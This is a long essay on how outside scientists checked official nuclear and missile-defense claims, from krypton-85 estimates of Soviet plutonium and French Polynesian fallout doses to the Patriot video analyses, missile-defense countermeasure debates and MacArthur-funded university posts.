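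Von Hippel, Albright and Levi published the full calculation in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (1986), a year after their Scientific American article. They first had to work out how much krypton-85 the whole atmosphere contained. Most of the accurate measurements came from Europe, where British and French reprocessing plants could more than double the concentration hundreds of kilometers downwind. So they used readings that other scientists had taken on ships sailing the length of the Atlantic, along with a simple model of how slowly air mixes between the hemispheres. They put the uncertainty in the total at about 5 percent.

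They also had to add back the gas that had decayed. Between the start of 1981 and the start of 1984, the average concentration rose by 1.4 picocuries per cubic meter. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity, and a picocurie is a trillionth of one.) Over the whole atmosphere, this amounts to 5.6 million curies. Another 13.4 million curies had decayed during those three years, so the world must have released 19 million, more than three times the measured increase.

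Next they subtracted the krypton from other sources. They reconstructed American releases mainly from the power output of the plutonium reactors, and British releases from the heat that Britain's power stations had generated. Atmospheric bomb tests had added about 3 million curies, small plants in Europe and Japan 1.5 million, and leaks from stored fuel less than 1 million. Where they could compare their estimates with reported releases, as in Britain, the two usually agreed well. But the reported releases from France's plant at La Hague were about 50 percent higher than they calculated, and the French government did not answer their repeated requests for an explanation. They published the discrepancy and estimated that it changed the result by less than 1 million curies.

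This left 60 million curies for the Soviet Union through 1983, give or take 10 million. A reactor that makes weapon-grade plutonium also makes about 0.43 curies of krypton-85 for each gram of plutonium, so

$$\frac{60 \times 10^{6}\ \text{curies}}{0.43\ \text{curies per gram}} \approx 140\ \text{tonnes},$$

with an uncertainty of 25 tonnes. The range is wide partly because subtraction magnifies errors. Their figures imply that all countries together had released something like 145 million curies. An error of 5 percent in that total is about 7 million curies, or 12 percent of the Soviet share.

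Von Hippel and his coauthors called the 140 tonnes an upper bound, since some of the krypton must have come from submarine fuel, research reactors and other sources unrelated to weapons plutonium. To gauge the size of this effect, they applied the method to the United States. It gave 110 tonnes of American plutonium, while better data gave about 90. If the Soviet mix of fuel had been similar, the Soviet figure would have been around 115 tonnes.

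Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has declared how much plutonium the Soviets made. The best later check is Diakov's *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011), which uses memoirs and newly published Soviet documents to estimate each reactor's output year by year. His total of 145 tonnes includes everything produced until 2010, so the comparable figure is the sum of his yearly estimates through 1983, about 94 tonnes. The upper bound therefore held, but the actual amount was probably about a third lower and outside the stated range. Von Hippel and his coauthors also overestimated the production rate since mid-1972, calculating 7.4 tonnes a year, give or take 2.8, compared with Diakov's figure of about 4.5.

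Part of the error probably came from a bad source. The 1986 report relied on an American government contractor's claim that the Soviet Union had not yet built a commercial-size plant to reprocess power-reactor fuel. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, such a plant had been running at Ozersk since 1976. The krypton it released would have looked like evidence of more weapons plutonium.

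None of this weakened the policy argument, because *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Scientific American, 1985) had claimed only that the two stocks were "roughly comparable." At 94 tonnes for the Soviet Union and about 90 for the United States, they were closer than the original estimate suggested. The American figure also held up fairly well against the roughly 85 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that the United States declared in 1996.

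The same method would be less useful against a small secret plant today. *Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory* estimates that the atmosphere held about 5,500 petabecquerels of krypton-85 (roughly 150 million curies) at the end of 2009, about twice as much as in the early 1980s. *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* concludes that this background makes small- or medium-scale plutonium production much harder to detect.

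### Fallout in Polynesia

Sébastien Philippe, who also works on verifying warheads at Princeton, used old government records instead of new measurements. France carried out 41 atmospheric nuclear tests over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. People who were there and later developed one of 23 types of cancer can claim compensation, unless the government's compensation committee shows that they could not have received more than 1 millisievert of radiation in any year, the French limit for public exposure from nuclear activities. The committee based its decisions on calculations the French Atomic Energy Commission made in 2006, and has acknowledged that it never checked them.

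France had declassified many of the original records in 2013. The investigative newsroom Disclose (2021) worked on them for two years with Philippe and the research group Interprt. The World (2021) put the number of documents at more than 2,000. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2022) then set out the calculations in Science & Global Security.

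The most important test was Centaure, a 4-kiloton explosion on July 17, 1974. The radioactive cloud rose to 5,200 meters instead of the predicted 8,500, and the wind carried it to Tahiti, home to two-thirds of the population, in about two days. The Atomic Energy Commission had calculated a dose of 0.45 millisieverts for an adult in the area around Papeete, the capital, well under the threshold.

Philippe and colleagues found two apparent errors. The commission had counted only one day of fallout at Tahiti's main monitoring station, and the total over several days was 1.36 times as high. It had also assumed that Papeete received 13 percent as much fallout as the station. A 1974 map showed up to 30 percent on the roads, and open ground might have had 39 percent, three times the commission's figure. Correcting both errors would raise the estimated dose from fallout in the air and on the ground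 by a factor of about four.

The dose from food is harder to establish. The records contained no measurements of vegetables from the Papeete market that July, so the commission had used values from the least contaminated market on the island. Philippe and his coauthors used values from the most contaminated district because people might have bought vegetables from there. They then allowed for measurement error and calculated an upper bound of 1.24 millisieverts for an adult.

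Correcting the two errors alone brings the adult dose to about 0.76 millisieverts. Using different vegetables in the calculation raises it to about 1.02, and the allowance for measurement error accounts for the rest of the increase. With the commission's vegetables, the upper bound would be about 0.98, just under the threshold. Whether most adults in Papeete qualify therefore depends on where their vegetables came from in July 1974, which nobody can now find out.

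Under French law, this sort of doubt is supposed to favor the claimant, so an upper bound is the right figure to calculate. The result is also supported by the French authorities' own records from the 1970s, which assigned Papeete doses totaling more than 1 millisievert for 1974. But readers can easily mistake an upper bound for a best estimate. Euronews (2021) reported that the study found that around 110,000 people had been exposed. The published paper says this many people, about 90 percent of the population, *could* have received more than 1 millisievert in a year.

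Philippe's statement to The World that France had underestimated exposure "by factors of two to 10" needs a similar qualification. The factor of ten comes from the Rigel test, which had few measurements. For the other four tests affecting the outer islands, the factor was between 1.5 and 4, and key records for two of those tests are still closed.

The paper estimates that the 110,000 people developed about 10,000 cancers of the recognized types between 1975 and 2020, about a hundred times as many as the radiation would be expected to cause. Fallout might thus account for something like 100 of them, and no test can identify which ones. A critic could reasonably object to the law, though not to the paper, on the grounds that a compensation scheme based on the new estimates would mostly pay people whose cancers had other causes. The old system had the opposite problem, paying 31 of 1,039 applicants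 between 2010 and 2017.

The official response to *Toxique*, the book Philippe wrote from the investigation, was mixed. President Emmanuel Macron went to Tahiti in July 2021, promised to open the archives and said that France owed French Polynesia a "debt." Philippe told Princeton University that the book led Macron to apologize in Tahiti, open the archives, improve compensation and clean up pollution, but press reports at the time of the visit noted that Macron did not apologize. A French minister denied that the state had lied, and the Atomic Energy Commission defended its work in a book of its own in 2022. In 2025 a parliamentary inquiry recommended an official apology and an end to the 1-millisievert threshold.

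### Silos and tunnels in China

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a young researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center, used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. Large inflatable domes hid many of the holes from satellites but were easy to spot. China had used similar domes at a missile training site where analysts had already identified silos, and the domes near Yumen stood in a grid, about 3 kilometers apart. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, and another analyst found a third in Inner Mongolia. The three fields had about 300 silos in total.

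Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. Anyone with access to the images could compare the site with real wind farms nearby, and the Pentagon later reported that China had finished the silos and put missiles in some of them. The images could not show how many silos would hold missiles. China might fill all 300, or it might move a smaller number of missiles among them so that an attacker would have to target every silo.

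Ten years earlier, Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, had drawn a much larger conclusion from weaker evidence. He and his students had spent years collecting Chinese documents, videos and satellite images about the tunnels where China hides missiles. Chinese state media had described some 5,000 kilometers of tunnels. Karber suggested in 2011 that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside analysts thought it had no more than a few hundred.

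The tunnels were real, but their length is weak evidence of the number of warheads. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to build long tunnels, because it needs most of its missiles to survive a first strike. The bigger problem was the source of the warhead figure, which Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics traced through Chinese websites to an essay that someone had posted on an internet discussion group in the mid-1990s. Dozens of sites had repeated the essay, which made the figure look independently confirmed.

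Karber could have checked the figure of 3,000 warheads against estimates of China's fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) had published detailed estimates of China's production a year earlier. At 3 kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads would need 9 tonnes, and outside estimates put China's stock at around 2 tonnes. He would have had to find evidence that China had produced several times more plutonium, or explain how it could build most of its weapons without plutonium. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and, even after several years of rapid growth, at only a little over 600 warheads in 2024.

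### The Khan Sheikhoun paper

Science & Global Security had its own failure with a paper about a chemical attack. On April 4, 2017, the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held Syrian town. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian government was responsible and that an aircraft had probably dropped the bomb. Theodore Postol, who had earlier used television footage to dispute the Army's claims about its Patriot missile, disagreed. He, the mathematician Goong Chen and others simulated the craters that different weapons would have made in the road, and argued that an artillery rocket with an explosive warhead fitted the actual crater better than a bomb dropped from the air.

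The journal accepted the paper in 2019. While the paper awaited publication, Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public evidence, attacked its argument. The editors then said they had found problems in how they had reviewed and revised the manuscript, and decided not to publish it.

It was reasonable to study the crater, since anyone could examine it in photographs. But several weapons can leave similar craters, and a simulation can compare only the weapons that researchers include in it. The investigators also had metal fragments that seemed to match a Syrian chemical bomb and sarin impurities that matched the Syrian government's stockpile, and any account of the attack had to explain both. In the krypton work, by contrast, von Hippel and his coauthors listed the other possible sources and subtracted their contributions.

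The editors were right to stop the paper if their review had been inadequate, but they should have discovered the problem before accepting it. That may have been harder because Postol had been von Hippel's coauthor in the 1980s, and his record of proving officials wrong could have made another challenge to an official finding seem more plausible than it was. Withdrawing the paper so late also let the paper's supporters blame political pressure. Publishing it with a detailed rebuttal would have kept the argument on the evidence.

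### What classified access would have changed

Access to secrets would have improved some of these estimates. The CIA had been using krypton-85 to estimate Soviet plutonium since the 1950s, and it had better measurements. Officials with good intelligence on China could have told Karber that he was off by a factor of ten or more. They also knew about the silos before Eveleth did. After the second field became public, U.S. Strategic Command remarked that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, but the command had said so only in general terms and had not shown its evidence.

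In March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile silos might kill 15,000 to 25,000 people. Some of the senators doubted this and asked for an outside review. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, the reviewers, who included Drell and Garwin, found that Pentagon analysts had assumed the warheads would explode too high to cause fallout. At that height, they would not have damaged the silos either. The analysts had also assumed that everyone downwind would find the best available shelter and stay there for up to four weeks. When the Pentagon used more realistic assumptions, its estimate rose to as many as 18 million deaths.

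Outsiders could have guessed that the first number was wrong, but they needed access to find out why. Von Hippel, an unpaid consultant to the review, went to the Pentagon and talked to the people who had done the calculations. The Senate committee then published the findings, and he thinks it printed a few hundred copies. He and Drell retold the story in 1976 in Scientific American, which sold about half a million copies.

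In the 1980s von Hippel and his colleagues at Princeton used public data to estimate the casualties from a nuclear attack, scaling up the effects of the Hiroshima bomb. Postol persuaded them to include deaths from fire, which the government had left out. Afterward an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory telephoned and said, "I wish we had your resources!" Livermore's budget was more than a thousand times the size of Princeton's, but the caller envied the group's freedom to choose its own questions. The laboratory had not let him calculate the casualties from such an attack until someone asked him to check Princeton's results.

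With a clearance, von Hippel might have learned a better figure than 140 tonnes, but he could not have published it, and he would have had to be careful even when discussing public estimates. Philippe would have lost more. The closed files might have settled what happened in the two tests he could not fully check, but secret numbers would not have helped a Polynesian whose claim the committee has rejected, because a lawyer could not have put them before a judge.

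## MIT's tests of official claims about missile defense

The secret programs studied at MIT were often American. Physicists and engineers there repeatedly asked whether missile defense would still work once an opponent tried to defeat it. An intercontinental missile's warhead coasts for about 20 minutes above the atmosphere, where no air slows light objects more than heavy ones. A balloon released beside the warhead therefore travels along with it, and the defender must either tell them apart or shoot at both. Air drag separates them on the way down, but a defense that waits until then can protect only a small area. The attacker can also study the defense before choosing a countermeasure, so a successful test against a known target is weak evidence that the defense would work in a real attack.

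### An engineer's program

MIT founded its Defense and Arms Control Studies Program in 1976 and renamed it the Security Studies Program in 1996. Jack Ruina, the first director, was a professor of electrical engineering. He had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which did much of the early research on missile defense, and then the Institute for Defense Analyses. He was the vice president in charge of MIT's defense laboratories in the late 1960s, when students were protesting against them. The program traces its origins partly to seminars on nuclear weapons that Ruina ran with Rathjens, another former official who had come to doubt the policies he served.

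Ruina had already argued against missile defense in public. In 1964, he and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann told a Pugwash conference in India that such defenses would speed up the arms race. Few of the Soviet scientists there accepted this argument at the time.

MIT's Defense and Arms Control Studies Program took money from the defense industry as well as from foundations. Its supporters in 1996 included Carnegie, Ford, a Lockheed Martin division and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The director, Harvey Sapolsky, joked in the program's *Annual Report* (1996) that its motto was "Biting the hand that feeds us." The faculty then included natural scientists and engineers, most of whom MIT later lost. One of them, the physicist George Lewis, had been a fellow at Cornell's and Stanford's centers. He worked with Theodore Postol, who had also come from Stanford.

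### Lasers in space

President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. A year later Ashton Carter, then a physicist at MIT, assessed its proposed lasers and particle beams for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Carter, who had access to classified research, concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too unlikely to be the basis for public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office refused after having other experts review it.

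Some of the other critics were careless. The Union of Concerned Scientists first estimated that a laser defense would need 2,400 satellites, then cut the number to 800 and later to about 300, according to the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow, who supported the program. Even 300 laser satellites would have been far beyond anyone's ability to build, but the error let supporters say that the critics had adjusted their calculations to suit their politics.

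The American Physical Society's 1987 report was harder to dismiss. Its panel included scientists from industry and the weapons laboratories, and the government gave them classified briefings. The panel estimated that researchers would need at least ten years to learn whether beam weapons could work and survive an attack. Chemical lasers, for example, would have to become at least a hundred times more powerful. The panel gave no opinion on whether the country should build a missile defense.

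By then the administration had adopted a version of MIT's question. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in 1985 that a defense should be able to survive attack and should cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. The lasers never came close to meeting this standard, but funding continued, even after thousands of physicists pledged to refuse it. Later in the decade the program shifted from beams toward small interceptors, probably in part because of the technical criticism.

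### The Patriot's falling score

Arguments about the Strategic Defense Initiative concerned weapons that nobody had built, but in the 1991 Gulf War an army used a missile defense in combat for the first time. About 80 of Iraq's modified Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and adapted it for use against short-range missiles only in the late 1980s. Its interceptor exploded near the Scud and sprayed metal fragments forward, which could destroy a warhead from 5 to 10 meters away.

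On television these explosions looked like hits, and during the war officials claimed that the Patriot had stopped nearly every incoming missile. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) report in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* that the official success rate fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992, where it stayed.

The definition of success also changed. At a congressional hearing in April 1992, an Army general explained that when President Bush had spoken of Patriots intercepting Scuds, this meant only that their paths had crossed in the sky. The 59 percent figure used a stricter measure and works out to 26 successes in 44 engagements. In 22 of those successes, the warhead was destroyed or disabled. In the other four, the Army believed that a Patriot had knocked the warhead off course or weakened its explosion.

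The Army had little data for any of these scores. Patriot units had no automatic recorders, for fear that recording would make the system malfunction. The computer reported a probable kill when a Patriot exploded where the Scud was supposed to be, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion could destroy the warhead. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer spent 24 days inspecting impact sites, often after the craters had been filled in. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), Patriot operators sometimes reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The committee also objected that the Army had paid Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, $520,000 to help analyze the missile's performance.

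The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the Army's classified evidence. The Army had high confidence that it had destroyed about 11 warheads, or a quarter of those it engaged. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud, for only four warheads, or about 9 percent of those engaged. The true number of kills could have been higher, because this figure includes only those for which the Army had strong evidence.

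No one disputes the Patriot's worst failure, on February 25, 1991, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes this to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and rounded each one slightly. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar was searching the wrong area. The Army had learned of a loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks earlier.

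### Damage in Israel

Postol began with evidence much weaker than the video he used later. In April 1991 he told a House committee that 13 Scuds had fallen around Tel Aviv before the Patriots arrived, damaging 2,698 apartments and wounding 115 people. After the Patriots arrived, he said, they engaged 11 Scuds, but 7,778 apartments were damaged and 168 people were wounded. If the Patriots had stopped nearly every warhead, one would expect much less damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Scud-Buster's Effectiveness Questioned* reported that, under questioning, he acknowledged that his assessment was speculative and that some of the "damaged" apartments might only have had broken windows.

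This was a serious weakness. In a fuller count from the Israeli newspaper Ma'ariv, the number of damaged apartments per missile rose from 254 to 334 once the Patriots were operating, while the number seriously damaged or destroyed fell from 40 to 34. With so few missiles, one Scud landing on a crowded block could have produced either difference. When Postol published the argument in the journal International Security the following winter, he said the increase was not statistically significant. He reasonably claimed only that the numbers did not fit a success rate of 96 percent.

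Robert Stein, a Raytheon engineer, replied in the same journal that missiles had killed or injured thousands of people in Iranian cities in the 1980s but had directly killed only one or two in Israel. However, Iraq had cut the warheads on the Scuds it fired at Israel to about 300 kilograms to give them more range, and Israelis had warning and shelters. The missiles also caused no direct deaths in Israel in the days before the Patriots arrived, so the Patriots can't explain the low toll by themselves.

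Some of the damage came from the Patriots. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) recalls incidents in which, by Ma'ariv's count, one Israeli died, 44 were wounded and 4,156 apartments were "destroyed." The Army blamed Scuds that had got through, but an ABC cameraman had filmed what happened, and an Israeli defense spokesman conceded that Patriots were responsible. ("Destroyed" must be wrong, since Ma'ariv counted only about 9,000 damaged apartments in the whole Patriot period, most of them lightly.)

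### Measuring misses on television

The cameraman's tape suggested that news footage would be a better source. News crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from hotel roofs, and Lewis and Postol (1993) analyzed the tapes frame by frame in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*.

Television shows 30 frames a second, so a Scud falling at about 2 kilometers a second moves roughly 70 meters between frames, much farther than the distance from which a Patriot could destroy it. Raytheon and the Army argued that analysts could not tell a hit from a miss on television tapes. Lewis and Postol agreed that analysts could not tell a hit from a near miss, but thought they could identify a very large miss.

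Air stops the hot gas from a Patriot's warhead almost at once, so the fireball marks where the missile exploded. Lewis and Postol found the first frame with a fireball and measured its distance from the Scud on the screen. They used the distance the Scud moved per frame, $d$, as their unit. If the fireball is $N$ units behind the Scud on its path, the Patriot exploded at most one frame earlier, so the real distance at that moment was at least

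$$(N-1)\,d.$$

They did not need to know the camera's angle, because it shortens both distances on the screen in the same proportion. They called an attempt a clear miss only if $N$ was about 3 or more. With $d$ at 70 meters, the Patriot was then at least 140 meters away. The clear misses averaged about ten units.

In other cases the fireball covered the Scud. This did not show whether the Patriot had damaged it, because the fireballs looked far larger on video than the area in which a Patriot could do damage. Lewis and Postol therefore looked at what came out of the fireball and whether there was a flash when it reached the ground.

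On January 26, 1991, two Patriots were fired at one Scud over Riyadh. The first exploded about 630 meters behind the Scud, which was falling in a corkscrew and then broke apart. The second Patriot's fireball covered both the warhead and a large piece of debris, and Postol thought the Patriot had homed in on the debris. The warhead emerged from the fireball and exploded on wasteland 11 seconds later. The Army apparently scored the engagement as a success.

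The Scuds corkscrewed and shed debris by accident, because Iraqi engineers had done a poor job of lengthening them to increase their range. But a competent opponent might produce similar effects on purpose. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets.

Of 33 attempts that Lewis and Postol could classify, 25 were clear misses and eight were overlaps. They found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, his congressional testimony, Postol (1992) had calculated how unlikely an early version of this result would be if the Army was right. If three Patriots go after each Scud and each has a chance $p$ of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is

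$$1-(1-p)^3.$$

For this to be 80 percent, the rate the Army then claimed for Saudi Arabia, $p$ must be about 42 percent. The odds against seeing only one hit in 26 attempts would then be more than 60,000 to 1. At the same hearing the Army lowered its Saudi figure to 70 percent, which reduces the odds to about 2,600 to 1. These odds are overstated because they assume that each Patriot succeeds or fails independently, whereas three Patriots chasing the same debris will all miss for the same reason. Even so, the misses would have to be heavily clustered for the tapes to fit the Army's claimed rate.

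### What the physicists' panel could check

In October 1992 the GAO, which had just criticized the Army's evidence, told a Republican congressman that the videotapes could not be used to determine how many Scuds the Patriot hit. But GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) mostly collected expert opinions, including those of people who built and tested the Patriot, and the auditors did no technical review of the videos. One opinion was that the fireballs were only about ten meters across. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist and the most active outside critic of the video work, had relied on a similar figure but abandoned it the next year.

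The American Physical Society then appointed a panel under Jeremiah Sullivan, a physicist at the University of Illinois. In May 1993 the panel brought Postol, Lewis, Zimmerman, Raytheon engineers and government experts together for a day. The panel used only unclassified material. Its members watched the tapes and examined the method in detail but did not repeat the measurements. Their review came out in 1999, more than eight years after the war.

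Sullivan and his colleagues found most of the objections to the video evidence "largely wanting." The tapes were imprecise, as the critics said, but they could still reveal an error of hundreds of meters. Critics had also suggested that the bright objects on the tapes were not warheads. The panel replied that the objects fell from 11 kilometers in about 12 seconds, close to the 10 or so that a warhead would take and well short of the 25 to 50 for a tumbling fuel tank. The panel corrected Lewis and Postol on one point, concluding that friction with the air could not explain why the warheads were so bright. Something was probably burning, but the panel could not say what.

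The disagreement with the Army did not depend on a few doubtful cases. By then, Lewis and Postol had scored up to 29 engagements, finding no kills and as many as 28 failures. The Army's 59 percent success rate implied only 18 failures in the entire war. When Sullivan and colleagues kept only the engagements with a ground flash or extensive damage, 19 engagements remained.

In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) disputed this core of 19. They accepted the eight engagements with extensive damage as failures. Nearly all the others were flashes, and they argued that a flash need not come from an exploding warhead, because an intact Scud hitting the ground releases more energy from its speed alone than the explosive in its warhead does. The panel had reasoned that because the Army found only four duds in the war, all the other warheads that came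 down must have exploded. Stein and his coauthors, two of whom worked for Raytheon, replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads intact enough to identify, and that others had failed to explode and left small craters.

This is a good objection, and the panel should have considered it more carefully, but it is not enough to defend the Army's score. Stein and colleagues concede that some of the flashes were exploding warheads. If only six of the 11 were, adding the eight agreed failures would make 14, and the Army's total would allow only four more in the other 25 engagements. The Patriot would then have had to succeed in 84 percent of the engagements whose endings the cameras missed, a much higher rate than the Army claimed for the whole war.

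Their other main argument was that a successful intercept could look like a clear miss if the Patriot crossed the Scud's path at an angle of 30 degrees and the camera was looking almost straight up that path. They constructed an example in which the apparent gap was 3.8 units, so three units was not an absolutely safe threshold. But according to the panel, only one of the 32 attempts it reviewed came close to that viewing angle, and most of the gaps were much larger.

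Stein and colleagues also said that in two engagements where the tape showed only clear misses, searchers had found Scud debris with holes made by a Patriot or Patriot fragments in it. Outsiders cannot check this, but it may well be true, since another Patriot could have hit the Scud off camera, as the panel itself had noted.

Neither side was fully independent. Raytheon had an interest in the Patriot's reputation. Lewis and Postol had thanked Dan Fenstermacher for comments on their 1993 paper, and he later served on the panel that reviewed it. Another panel member, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, supported the overall conclusions but had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead. The most useful independent evidence comes from two Israeli officials. Moshe Arens, the defense minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, the military chief of staff, both said that the Patriot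 had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, where the U.S. Army claimed a 40 percent success rate.

The review could not establish the Patriot's real success rate because the tapes covered at most about two-thirds of the engagements. Finding the rate would have required comparing the tapes with the Army's classified scores for each Scud. The society offered to do this in March 1994, but the Pentagon declined two months later, saying the study would add little. The evidence fits a success rate below 10 percent much better than one near 60 percent, but the Army has never withdrawn its figure.

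Postol told Congress that before the war he might have considered 10 percent "a pretty good performance." He also called the Patriot a political success, presumably because it had reassured people under attack. He complained that Congress was about to decide how much to spend on missile defense based on a false record.

### The next Patriots

The Army fixed many of the problems. It began fitting Patriots with digital recorders, improved the fuse and software, and later bought a new interceptor that destroys a missile by hitting it directly. Stein and colleagues say that engineers had identified most of the faults without help from MIT, some of them during the war. They are probably right, and the critics had more effect on what Congress believed than on the Patriot's design.

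The Patriot did better in Iraq in 2003, but as *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) points out, it faced slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991. Two low-flying cruise missiles got past it, and Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Later versions have destroyed much faster missiles over Ukraine. But the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September, after Russia apparently changed how its missiles maneuver in their final seconds.

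Postol was less successful when he applied his method to Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets. In 2014 he argued from videos of interceptor smoke trails that the system destroyed perhaps 5 percent of warheads, while Israel claimed about 90 percent. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, later used damage and casualty data to estimate that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 percent of threatening rockets that year. Armstrong's estimate for 2012 was under 32 percent, so Postol may have been closer to the truth about that year's fighting. But a smoke trail shows the interceptor's angle of approach, and a bad angle is much weaker evidence of failure than a miss of several hundred meters.

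### Balloons and burn times

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration planned to defend the whole country against a few long-range missiles from a state such as North Korea. The interceptors would hit warheads above the atmosphere, where decoys work best. In April 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the MIT program published *Countermeasures*, by 11 physicists and engineers, including Lewis and Postol. It argued that any country able to build such a missile could also defeat the defense. The attacker could put the warhead in a metal-coated balloon and release it among many empty ones, or cool the warhead's surface so that the interceptor's heat sensor detected it too late. American intelligence agencies had said much the same about countermeasures the year before.

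President Clinton put off deployment in September 2000 and mentioned countermeasures among his reasons, although a test had also failed in July. This was the closest the critics came to a decision in their favor. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and his administration installed the first interceptors in Alaska two years later. By the end of 2023, the system had hit its target in 12 of 21 tests, all of which the Pentagon had scheduled and designed.

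A defense can avoid decoys by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning, before it can release any. The American Physical Society studied this approach, called boost-phase defense, in a 2003 report led by Daniel Kleppner of MIT and Frederick Lamb of Illinois. A solid-fueled missile burns for only about three minutes, and the defender needs part of that time to detect it and work out where it is going. Interceptors on land or ships would therefore have to be very close, often closer than geography allowed.

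Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but most of them are somewhere else at any given moment. Suppose each can reach a missile within a distance $r$ in the time available. It covers an area of about $\pi r^2$ on a planet with an area of $4\pi R^2$, so keeping one in range requires roughly

$$\frac{4R^2}{r^2}$$

interceptors. With $r$ at 500 kilometers and the Earth's radius $R$ at 6,400, this is about 650. Careful choice of orbits lowers the number, while delays and backup shots raise it. The 2003 study estimated that stopping a single missile would take a thousand or more. If the opponent builds a faster-burning missile that halves $r$, the number quadruples. If it launches ten missiles at once from the same place, the defender needs about ten times as many interceptors.

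The Pentagon spent several more years and billions of dollars on an aircraft that would shoot down rising missiles with a laser. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to be useful from a safe distance. Otherwise the plane would have to circle almost inside Iran. The physicists had described the same range problem in 2003, but the Pentagon did not act on it until Gates, who was looking for savings, cut the program back. The program later ended.

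Some critics saw promise in boost-phase defense. In 2017 Postol and Garwin proposed putting interceptors on drones near North Korea, whose long-range missiles then used liquid fuel and burned relatively slowly. In 2023 North Korea flew a solid-fueled long-range missile, which made the idea much harder to carry out.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defense for the whole country, including interceptors in space. Earlier presidents had limited the national system to defending against small attacks, but Trump's system was also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. In May he said the system, which he named Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion, be ready before his term ended, and stop "very close to 100 percent" of missiles.

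The American Physical Society had published another report that March, by a panel led by Lamb. The panel considered only North Korea and concluded that the United States still could not build a reliable defense against even a few of its missiles, and that many of the hard problems would probably remain unsolved for 15 years. If so, a reliable defense against Russia, which has hundreds of long-range missiles and has worked on countermeasures for decades, will take much longer. The report did not slow the program. Congress approved about $25 billion that summer, and in November the Space Force gave companies the first contracts for prototype interceptors, which were still in development in 2026.

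Supporters are right that launching satellites has become much cheaper since 2003. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that this had lowered the cost of an interceptor constellation by 30 to 40 percent. A system meant to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would still cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

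## The MacArthur Foundation's attempt to create permanent university posts

Senior physicists can study missile defense for the American Physical Society while their departments pay them to do physics, but a younger scientist who wants to work on weapons policy full-time needs a university that will pay for that work. By 2000 American universities had almost stopped creating such jobs, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supported the field since 1984, decided to try to get them to start again.

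### Why scientists could not get tenure

An American professor gets a permanent job by winning tenure, usually after about six years on probation. The decision normally starts in a department, where senior colleagues judge the candidate's research by the standards of their field.

Physics departments "do not see nuclear weapons policy analysis as physics," von Hippel said in Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003). He said molecular biology departments took the same view of work on biological weapons policy. A physicist may need years of training to work out whether a detector can recognize a warhead, but the answer is not a discovery about nature. Many physicists advised the government on weapons, but few taught the subject or did unclassified research on it at their own universities.

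Political science departments were not much help either. They mostly hire people who develop and test theories about things like why states go to war, and estimating another country's plutonium stock is not that kind of work. One exception was Rathjens, who had a doctorate in chemistry and became a professor of political science at MIT, but he had already held several senior government jobs, experience that a new PhD would not have.

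That left the centers, which could hire scientists on soft money but generally could not give them tenure. Clifford Singer, a nuclear engineer who ran the arms control program at the University of Illinois, told the magazine that scientists doing interdisciplinary work had found it hard to get tenure.

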